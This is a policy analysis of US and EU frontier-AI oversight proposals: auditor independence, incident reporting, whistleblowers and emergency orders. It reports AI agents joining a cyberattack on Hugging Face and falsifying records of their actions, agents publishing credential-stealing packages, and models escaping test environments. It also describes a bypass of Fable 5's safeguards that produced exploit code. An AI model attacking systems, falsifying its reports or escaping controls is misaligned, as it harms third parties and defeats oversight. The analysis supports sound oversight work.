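The true cost is probably lower, because testers can work while the developer prepares the launch, and customers still have the previous model, so they lose only six weeks of the improvement. The cost could be higher for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since defenders lose those weeks too, and a foreign competitor might release something similar first. Giving defenders early access reduces their loss. Under the executive order, selected partners can get a model before the public does, and Warner's test-bed would let hospitals and utilities test their own networks against it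 while there is still time to repair them.

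## Independent auditors and government examiners

Tests show what a model can do, but someone also has to check that the developer ran the tests it promised, acted on the results, and promised enough. A national law can give this work to private auditors, whom the developer usually hires, or to government examiners.

### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. An adequacy assessment checks whether the framework is good enough.

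Suppose a framework requires a developer to test a model against a hardened network for five hours, and to tighten security for the weights if the model breaks in. The developer runs the test, the model doesn't break in, and the developer leaves its security unchanged. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong, but an adequacy assessor would object that five hours is too short, because even the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took longer.

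Compliance is easier to judge than adequacy, because the auditor compares what the company did with what it wrote down. But a company that promises very little will pass easily. ARI treats compliance as a technical finding that private firms could eventually help make. It treats adequacy as a policy judgement that the government should never delegate, because the findings help shape the next set of safety standards. The FRONTIER Act does almost the opposite and gives the adequacy judgement to private firms.

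| Instrument | Compliance | Adequacy | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No outside audit required | No outside audit required | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit | Not required | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Annual audit | Not required | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Annual audit | IVO reports at least every six months | Developer |
| ARI's proposal | Government, later with private firms | Government | Government at first, later shared |

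Anthropic's proposal relies on an independent evaluator to publicly review the company's risk reports. Publication puts the evaluator's reputation at stake, since anyone can later compare the review with what happened. This works well for small failures, which are frequent enough to reveal a careless evaluator, but a catastrophe would reveal one only after the harm was done.

### How two states dropped the mandate

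The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the signed text doesn't. California's SB 53 started without such a requirement. Legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Developers in both states now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS attributes the reversals to industry opposition and a lack of agreement on how to design the requirement.

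Opponents of a mandate had a reasonable case in 2025. Few firms could do the work, auditors had no accepted standards to apply, and every outsider with access to a developer's systems adds a risk of leaks. In Europe, companies also argued that the Code of Practice went beyond the AI Act by requiring outside evaluators. Yoshua Bengio answered that companies should not "grade their own homework". The expert report that Newsom commissioned had also proposed third-party evaluations.

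Most of these objections concern readiness, which a later start date can address. Illinois's law requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026), which gives auditors more than a year to prepare. Industry opposition has also weakened, at least at OpenAI, where a senior executive has endorsed mandatory third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Michigan's pending bill would also require audits, although CSIS thinks legislators may yet remove or soften that requirement.

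Under the Illinois law, the developer hires and pays the auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had generations to develop such standards, but frontier AI auditors have very few, and the law doesn't explicitly empower any agency to write them. Bullock considers the provisions well designed for a state law but expects auditors to compete for business by causing developers the least trouble. The main deterrent to hiring a rubber-stamp auditor would be the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after something went wrong.

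### The FRONTIER Act's audit and its licensed verifiers

The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act resembles the one in Illinois. Under the U.S. House text, a large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor doesn't need a licence, but neither party can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports any material departures from the framework and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

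A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation, which does need one. An applicant for a licence submits a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks and methods it will use, and how it will keep them up to date
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer has taken it
- the technical qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" acceptable risk mitigation in the models it assesses. No official could honestly make that finding, because a good plan improves the odds of catching a problem but can't ensure that the risks are acceptably mitigated. An applicant could meet the standard if the plan only had to be "reasonably designed to achieve" that result.

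Once hired, the IVO reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to negotiate over the wording. The developer has 14 days to describe its corrective action, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the action is enough.

The IVO must also file a supplementary report within seven days if new information convinces it that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. A result like Zero Energy could therefore prompt a new finding well before the next scheduled report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, for instance after a critical safety incident. If the IVO concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order.

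The rules on revoking licences contain the bill's best idea about incentives. An IVO loses its licence if its plan is materially misleading, its independence is compromised or its methods become obsolete. It also loses the licence if a model it verified lacks acceptable risk mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that finds a weakness can protect itself by reporting it and recommending an adequate remedy. Some IVOs may respond with long lists of minor recommendations, but these won't protect them if they omit the remedy that was needed.

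The bill undercuts this incentive by giving IVOs almost complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A person who suffers serious physical injury must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the rules can't be guilty of it. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants a competitive market of independent verifiers. In remarks collected by Lori Trahan's office in *What They're Saying*, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, that accountability would come almost entirely from the threat of losing a licence.

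Some protection from liability is sensible, because a small firm could hardly insure itself against a disaster that costs billions. ARI would allow limited protection while the government also examines the same area, and withdraw it once the public depends mainly on the private examination. Another option is to cap an IVO's liability at several times its annual fees. The firm could insure against that amount, and it would still pay something for carelessness.

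Bullock also complained that under the June draft, a developer could hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the advice. The July text only partly fixes this. The developer must respond to each recommendation and faces fines for failing to respond or for misleading the Under Secretary, but the section's fines don't apply to inadequate safeguards as such.

The sponsors may change these provisions. ARI considered the July bill better than the June draft but still in need of critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies how to audit AI companies, asked the sponsors to clarify parts of the auditing provisions. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

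### When the client chooses the auditor

In both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, the developer picks the examiner and pays the bill. Suppose an assessor makes $2 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the assessor an average of

0.5 × 10 × $2 million = $10 million

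The FRONTIER Act bans tying an auditor's fee to the result, but a developer can still pay this year's fee in full and hire someone else next year. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to favor the developer, even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions next year's contract.

The best evidence on how much auditor independence matters comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. Each plant normally hired and paid its own environmental auditor. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

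Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

That is a very large effect for a change in who hires the auditor, who pays and who checks the work. But the researchers made most of the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. It also relied on being able to measure a chimney's emissions twice. The lesson carries over well to compliance, because a second examiner can rerun a cyber test or re-read a company's records. But no instrument can measure whether a safety framework is adequate, and two honest assessors may disagree, so repeat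 checks would be much less effective at exposing a lenient assessment of adequacy.

Financial auditing is a mature profession, but companies still pay their own auditors. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The company collapsed the next year. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register and inspect auditors. The board's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) reported that in about 46 per cent of the audits that staff had reviewed, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on some point. Inspectors pick out riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct, so this figure doesn't measure how many company accounts are wrong. But it suggests that even licensed auditors with detailed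 standards need regular inspection, and AI assessors will start without such standards or experience.

### Rules that could protect independence

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, which would have to disclose their sources of funding and check their own staff for ties to the industry. Congress could also ban IVOs from selling other services to developers they assess, as Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling many services to audit clients. Rules about who can work as an assessor are harder to write, because many people who understand frontier models well have worked for a frontier developer, and a strict reading of "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" could exclude them. Requiring assessors to sell their shares and not assess their last employer for some years would exclude fewer experts.

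Licensing keeps out incompetent firms and lets the regulator revoke a firm's license. But licensing alone leaves those firms competing for the same few clients, so Bullock's case for a federal scheme depends on the agency's power to write detailed rules about conflicts of interest, funding and the minimum content of an assessment.

ARI would send all examination fees through a fund that the regulator runs, so a developer couldn't withhold payment or haggle over the price of a difficult audit. This does little about the $10 million problem if the developer still chooses the assessor, because the fund would pay whichever firm the developer picked.

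ARI also wants to cap the share of revenue that an IVO can earn from any one developer, with the cap calibrated to the size of the market. There are too few frontier developers for a strict cap. An assessor that worked only for five of them, and earned the same from each, would get 20 per cent of its revenue from every client, so it could not meet a 10 per cent cap without other business. Larger firms with other clients could meet a low cap easily, but their AI teams might still depend on one developer for most of their work.

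Compulsory rotation makes each contract worth less. If the assessor in the earlier example had to leave after three years, a harsh report in the first year would put at most $6 million of profit at risk instead of $20 million, and the average cost would fall to $3 million. However, a new assessor needs months to learn how a complicated company works. Overlapping the old and new teams for one reporting period would preserve some of that knowledge.

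A regulator could also repeat a sample of each assessor's work and publish a rating of its accuracy. But a developer that wanted an easy audit might choose an assessor with a low rating. Ratings help only if they affect something assessors value, such as the number of assignments a firm receives.

Government assignment goes furthest, because a company that can't choose its assessor can't drop one for being strict. But an administration could assign the harshest assessor to a company it disliked, or the mildest to a friendly one. Choosing at random among the firms qualified in a particular area, with limits on how much work each firm can take, would largely prevent this. Congress could add random assignment to the FRONTIER Act and still use private assessors.

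### ARI's three phases

ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private firms later, if at all. In the first phase, federal teams would test the models while a standing oversight team, based on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, would examine each company's safety practices. The two complement each other because a test can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, and an inspection can reveal that the developer never ran the test.

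In the second phase, the government and an accredited IVO chosen by the developer both examine the developer in every area of risk. In the third, the developer chooses one IVO for each area and the government assigns another. A marked difference between two examinations triggers further scrutiny, and an assessor could lose its accreditation if the regulator finds bad faith. If the firms that developers choose are regularly more lenient than those the government assigns, the regulator will soon have the data to prove it.

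Each area moves to the next phase only when an official certifies, using fixed criteria, that enough accredited capacity exists. Even then, the government still carries out some of the examinations and makes the adequacy judgement itself. This preserves the skills it needs to check private work, because an agency that only reads other people's reports will eventually struggle to tell good ones from bad.

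The workload rises quickly. ARI names five areas of risk, so five developers would need 25 compliance examinations in each cycle of the first phase. In the second phase, the government and the IVOs would each carry out 25. In the third phase, the IVOs would carry out 50, and the government would also have to do its own share. ARI expects the government's main constraint to be the volume of work rather than a lack of competence.

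Government examiners have no clients to lose, but they may hope for a job at the company they inspect, so ARI would restrict such moves and rotate the teams. Examiners can also find problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review that April concluded that supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank act on them. A standing team needs deadlines for resolving its findings and senior officials who will enforce them.

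### Are there enough assessors?

ARI says that no healthy market for IVOs exists today and that one may never emerge. Specialist firms do test frontier models, and Irregular's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that some do it well. But judging a whole company's security, governance and release decisions is a broader job with much less of a track record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes four levels of assurance, from a limited audit over a fixed period to continuous checks that would withstand deliberate deception. It recommends the first level as a baseline for the industry and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The FRONTIER Act's "ongoing assessment" of the largest companies may well require more than that.

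Supporters of private verification reply that a market won't develop until a law creates demand for it. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, adds that verifiers, unlike static rules, can adapt to new technology. Both points are reasonable, but the demand would be small. Five very large developers would each need a report every six months, or ten a year in total. A team that spent four months on each report could write three a year, so four teams could do all the work. If four firms split the work, each would have one team, which is hardly enough to cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. With only one or two firms, there would be little competition, and developers would have almost no one to switch to when rotating auditors.

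The FRONTIER Act handles this poorly. The duty to hire an IVO begins no sooner than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. If no suitable firm applies, the largest developers never face an adequacy assessment, and the bill doesn't require the government to do one instead. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report on the market every year, but its reports wouldn't replace the assessments. AVERI has also asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements are ready. This is sensible because the Illinois audits could otherwise end before any IVO starts work.

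For these reasons, ARI's sequence is better than the FRONTIER Act's. Government examiners should assess adequacy from the start, and private firms can take on more of the work as they show they can do it. Congress would need to pay for the examiners, but it would know that someone would do the assessments.

### Records the examiner can check

Any examiner depends on the developer's records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Employees who reconstruct the reasons for a release six months later will probably remember the reassuring test results better than the worrying ones, even if they are honest.

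The bill gives both the compliance auditor and the IVO access to the unredacted documents, staff and systems they reasonably need. The IVO has stronger protections, because a developer's security restrictions on it must be "narrowly tailored" and it must report any material limits on its work. The developer can stop a compliance auditor from copying documents and can restrict note-taking. Having auditors work on the company's premises is a fair precaution for model weights and jailbreak methods. But an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a critical report, so the IVO's rules should apply to both.

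A law should also require developers to log each safety decision when they make it, along with the test results they relied on and the person who approved it. Auditors could then choose their own sample instead of reading what the company selected. If a developer makes 300 such decisions in a year and ten break its framework, an auditor who checks 30 at random has about a one in three chance of missing all ten. Checking 100 cuts that chance to about 2 per cent, provided the company logged all ten.

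## Incident reports, corrective orders and orders to stop

Between scheduled audits, a thief can copy a model's weights or a model can get out of its test environment. The government needs to hear about such events quickly and needs a lawful way to respond. In June 2026 the US federal government had no reporting duty to rely on and no power designed for AI, and it used a law written for exports to force two of the world's most capable models offline.

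### What developers must report

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of a reporting rule because it was alarming but caused no known injuries. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined the attack, and some agents falsified the records of what they had done. The agents were copies of OpenAI's models working on their own with software tools. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the European Commission's AI Office.

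California's SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the incident to anyone. The law treats theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of the best American model without triggering a report. Loss of control counts only under the same condition, and a third category requires harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only where this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and a company can easily persuade itself that it doesn't.

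The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't require an injury. It counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident, and any loss of control. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so if a model leaves its test environment and an engineer switches it off ten minutes later, the developer could argue that it never lost control. LawAI proposes that California instead list observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, and require a report whether or not harm follows. That is better drafting, and Congress could copy it. Anthropic proposes a weaker rule that counts stolen weights as an incident, but loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured.

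Deadlines for reporting incidents range from 24 hours to 15 days. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026). The FRONTIER Act also sets 72 hours, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Anthropic recommends 15 days.

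Fifteen days is too long a deadline for reporting stolen weights, because a thief can copy them in hours and begin removing the safeguards the same week. The best argument for a longer deadline is that early reports are often wrong, but a law can allow for that by requiring a short notice first and a full account later. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its first report but doesn't require a fuller one. Since the 72 hours start only when the developer notices an incident, a company with poor monitoring may never have to report. LawAI proposes closing that gap by requiring developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures.

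A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Suppose one in 200 escapes by a model ends in serious damage. A regulator that hears only about damage will, on average, learn of the problem at the 200th escape. LawAI would therefore require developers to report near misses, along with anything else they consider important for public safety. This could produce too many reports, because a developer that runs thousands of tests will see models probe the limits of many of them. A sensible rule would exempt attempts that a test was designed to provoke, unless the model escaped.

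Incident reports also need follow-up. SB 53 requires little more than the date, a "short and plain" description and the reason the incident qualifies, and California's emergency services office can't demand a technical investigation. LawAI proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, requiring developers to preserve evidence for five years, and allowing confidential alerts to other companies with the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review every developer's report, but includes no general power to compel testimony about an incident and no procedure for warning other developers.

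### The uncertain duty in Europe

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

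Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and didn't adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice get around this by including serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Code's signatories have five days to report. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI still finds the broader reading persuasive because the reporting duty is meant to inform regulators of dangers they can't see for themselves.

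It is also unclear how far the Act applies to purely internal models, and this matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, after the incident had begun. A similar attack by internal models alone might go unreported.

In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident. It hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Congress can avoid much of this confusion by naming cyberattacks in the definition of an incident and expressly covering internal models. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal models but doesn't name cyberattacks.

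### Whistleblowers

A developer's staff will often know about a danger before regulators do. The June draft of the Great American AI Act protected employees from retaliation only if they reported a violation of federal law. Bullock calls this a serious defect because dangerous work on frontier models may be legal, and state laws already protect people who report lawbreaking. Bullock prefers a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, which also protects anyone who tells a government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

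Proposals from outside Congress go further. Anthropic's proposal would require internal channels for anonymous reports and ban both retaliation and contracts that restrict good-faith reporting. Under ARI's plan, a whistleblower's report could prompt a special examination of the company.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard these cases can be to judge. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" ("OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks", Associated Press, October 2026). The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported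 being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

These accounts don't settle who is right, but they show a gap in the drafts. METR is a private organisation, and Grassley's bill, as Bullock describes it, protects disclosures to government agencies, so it might not help an employee whose employer objects to a conversation with an evaluator. Anthropic's version includes "other appropriate recipients", which might protect that employee. The FRONTIER Act gives auditors access to a developer's staff, and a law that depends on those conversations should protect the people who take part. Companies could still discipline someone who leaked weights or jailbreak methods.

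### The June 2026 release restrictions

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

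Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to officials by phone on Friday 12 June. He argued that such a specific bypass was less dangerous than a broad jailbreak, according to a Politico report quoted in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave the government's side, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused.

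The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

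Less than two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and opened the model to about 20 organisations, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and The National (2026) reported that the company didn't want such a rollout to become a long-term solution.

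Both sets of restrictions ended quickly. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding work more often. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had also lifted the limits on GPT-5.6, after CAISI tested it.

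Commerce attached conditions to Anthropic's release. The company promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter set no criteria for reinstating them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

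### Legal authority and due process

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

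It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Users send prompts and get answers, but never see the weights or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers the authority plausible, particularly for weights and perhaps for dangerous outputs. But he notes that in January the House passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

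The process was worse than the legal argument. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, including Obernolte, sent Commerce a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, whether other models met the same standard, and what would end the restriction. A company facing a shutdown should have those answers on the first day.

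Sacks defended the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that put a consumer product ahead of safety. By his account, Amazon's method gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order needed no review by other departments. The government has a point about speed, because a jailbreak for a model with hundreds of millions of users can spread within hours.

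The public evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. In an open letter, more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. Kessler told Congress that CAISI was the body that assessed such risks, yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government could settle the matter by publishing its evaluation without the dangerous details.

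Some critics object on principle. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argues that an opaque order nobody could foresee conflicts with the rule of law. EFF, a digital rights group, sees export controls on such software as a restriction on speech. Anthropic, by contrast, believes the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

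### Emergency orders in the proposals

The FRONTIER Act would create such a process. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", for instance after a referral from an IVO.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer must get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold one and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Every order must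 state the conditions for ending it.

This is much better than the June letter, but it gives the courts too little power. Under the House text, courts can review or suspend a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issues a final one. The government could impose restrictions like the Fable ones, which lasted 18 days, and withdraw them on day 44 without ever having to show a judge its evidence. The hearing is only a partial safeguard, because the Secretary can choose the hearing officer.

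Forty-five days is a long time for a company whose revenue comes mainly from one model. A developer at the bottom of the bill's "very large" tier earns $5 billion over three years, or about $1.67 billion a year, so it could lose

45 ÷ 365 × $1.67 billion ≈ $205 million

ARI involves a court much sooner. Its emergency order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If the government does, the order stays in force during an expedited review, but lapses if the court doesn't rule within a fixed period. The court can uphold the order only if there is substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If this had been the law in June, Commerce would have had until Monday evening to file its case against Fable. Three days is tight for assembling classified evidence over a weekend, but the government would only have to file by then. An official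 who has just shut down a major product should also already have the evidence.

Anthropic offers lawmakers several enforcement options. An agency could fine a developer, ban further releases until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to sue for these remedies, with temporary measures for imminent dangers. It could also let the agency act only on one of a few listed violations, such as a missing system card or an independent evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on the agency's own assessment of risk. This restriction would make politically motivated orders much harder to issue, but the government could not act on a serious danger that the evaluator had missed.

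Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue in which the provider offers binding commitments. The Fable dispute ended in a similar way, but the process had no basis in law.

| Power | Trigger | Duration | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
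| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Preliminary view that catastrophic risk is imminent | Up to 45 days | None before a final order, except on constitutional claims |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 90 days, renewable | Can overturn an arbitrary or unlawful order |
| ARI's emergency order | Present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Must approve any lasting order |
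| Anthropic's court option | Listed violations | Depends on the court | Government must sue |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of duties or systemic risk | No fixed limit | Can review on request |

The FRONTIER Act also lacks a power to order specific repairs when there is no emergency. Suppose a developer guards its weights so badly that a competent thief could take them, but no theft seems imminent. The Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order. The Attorney General could ask a court to make the developer follow its own framework, but that wouldn't help if the framework was too weak. Trahan's November revision proposes corrective orders, a natural way to fill this gap. A regulator that can order a specific repair has less reason to exaggerate a danger in order to shut a model down.

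### Penalties

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately. If a developer at the $5 billion floor breaks one rule for 30 days, the most it can pay is

$30 million ÷ $1.67 billion ≈ 1.8 per cent of a year's revenue

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine is 0.06 per cent, which is small enough to treat as a business expense. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The maximum would be about $50 million for the smaller company and $1.5 billion for the larger one. Under the American bill, fines for a single continuing violation would take 50 days to reach that amount for the smaller company and about four years for the larger one.

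Fining companies a percentage of revenue makes more sense than fining them by the day, because the bill most needs to deter the largest developers. Anthropic, which would be subject to these penalties, also recommends scaling them to global revenue. Daily fines do have an advantage when a company conceals something, since they keep growing until someone finds out.

The fine for defying an emergency order is higher, up to $10 million a day. That exceeds the smaller company's daily revenue of about $4.6 million, but the larger company takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine and still profit from defying the order. The bill therefore relies on court injunctions and on prison sentences of up to ten years for people who wilfully break an order. These are probably enough to make executives comply.

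### Political misuse and the lack of a lawful power

A government that can switch off a company's main product can use that power to punish the company, and Anthropic's history gives reason to worry about this. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, according to LawAI, although an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the later export order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills.

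These officials have already acted without an emergency power from Congress. Within hours, they used an export rule that has no public criteria, hearing or expiry date. Opponents can fairly ask why Congress should give them a new power, but refusing to pass a statute would leave that method available. It would also leave a more cautious administration unsure whether it could act at all if a model really were about to cause a disaster.

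Under the FRONTIER Act, no official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's emergency-order procedure, and a developer could sue if one did. This is one of the bill's most valuable provisions, but an official could avoid it by giving a different reason. The June letter, for example, cited military-intelligence uses. Amazon's report seems unlikely to have met the bill's standard of a present or impending catastrophe, so an official in the same position would have a strong incentive to look for another law.

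Informal pressure is also hard to prevent, because a company that has agreed to a request is unlikely to sue over it. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal.

Congress could widen the clause to cover any restriction based on what a model can do, while leaving in place ordinary export controls on the transfer of weights to foreign buyers. It could also require officials to put in writing any request to delay a release, and to send it to Congress within three days, as the bill already requires for emergency orders. Together with ARI's 72-hour deadline for going to court, these changes would let the government act on a real emergency the same evening and would put the evidence before a judge soon after.

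### Weights that are already public

An order to stop works on Fable because the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or can cut off. If a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, and they normally extend to modified versions of the model. The developer would have to stop distributing the files and running the model. But a stranger who had already downloaded a copy isn't acting with the developer, and the order may be unenforceable on servers abroad. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* similarly argues that export controls depend on physical chokepoints that software doesn't have.

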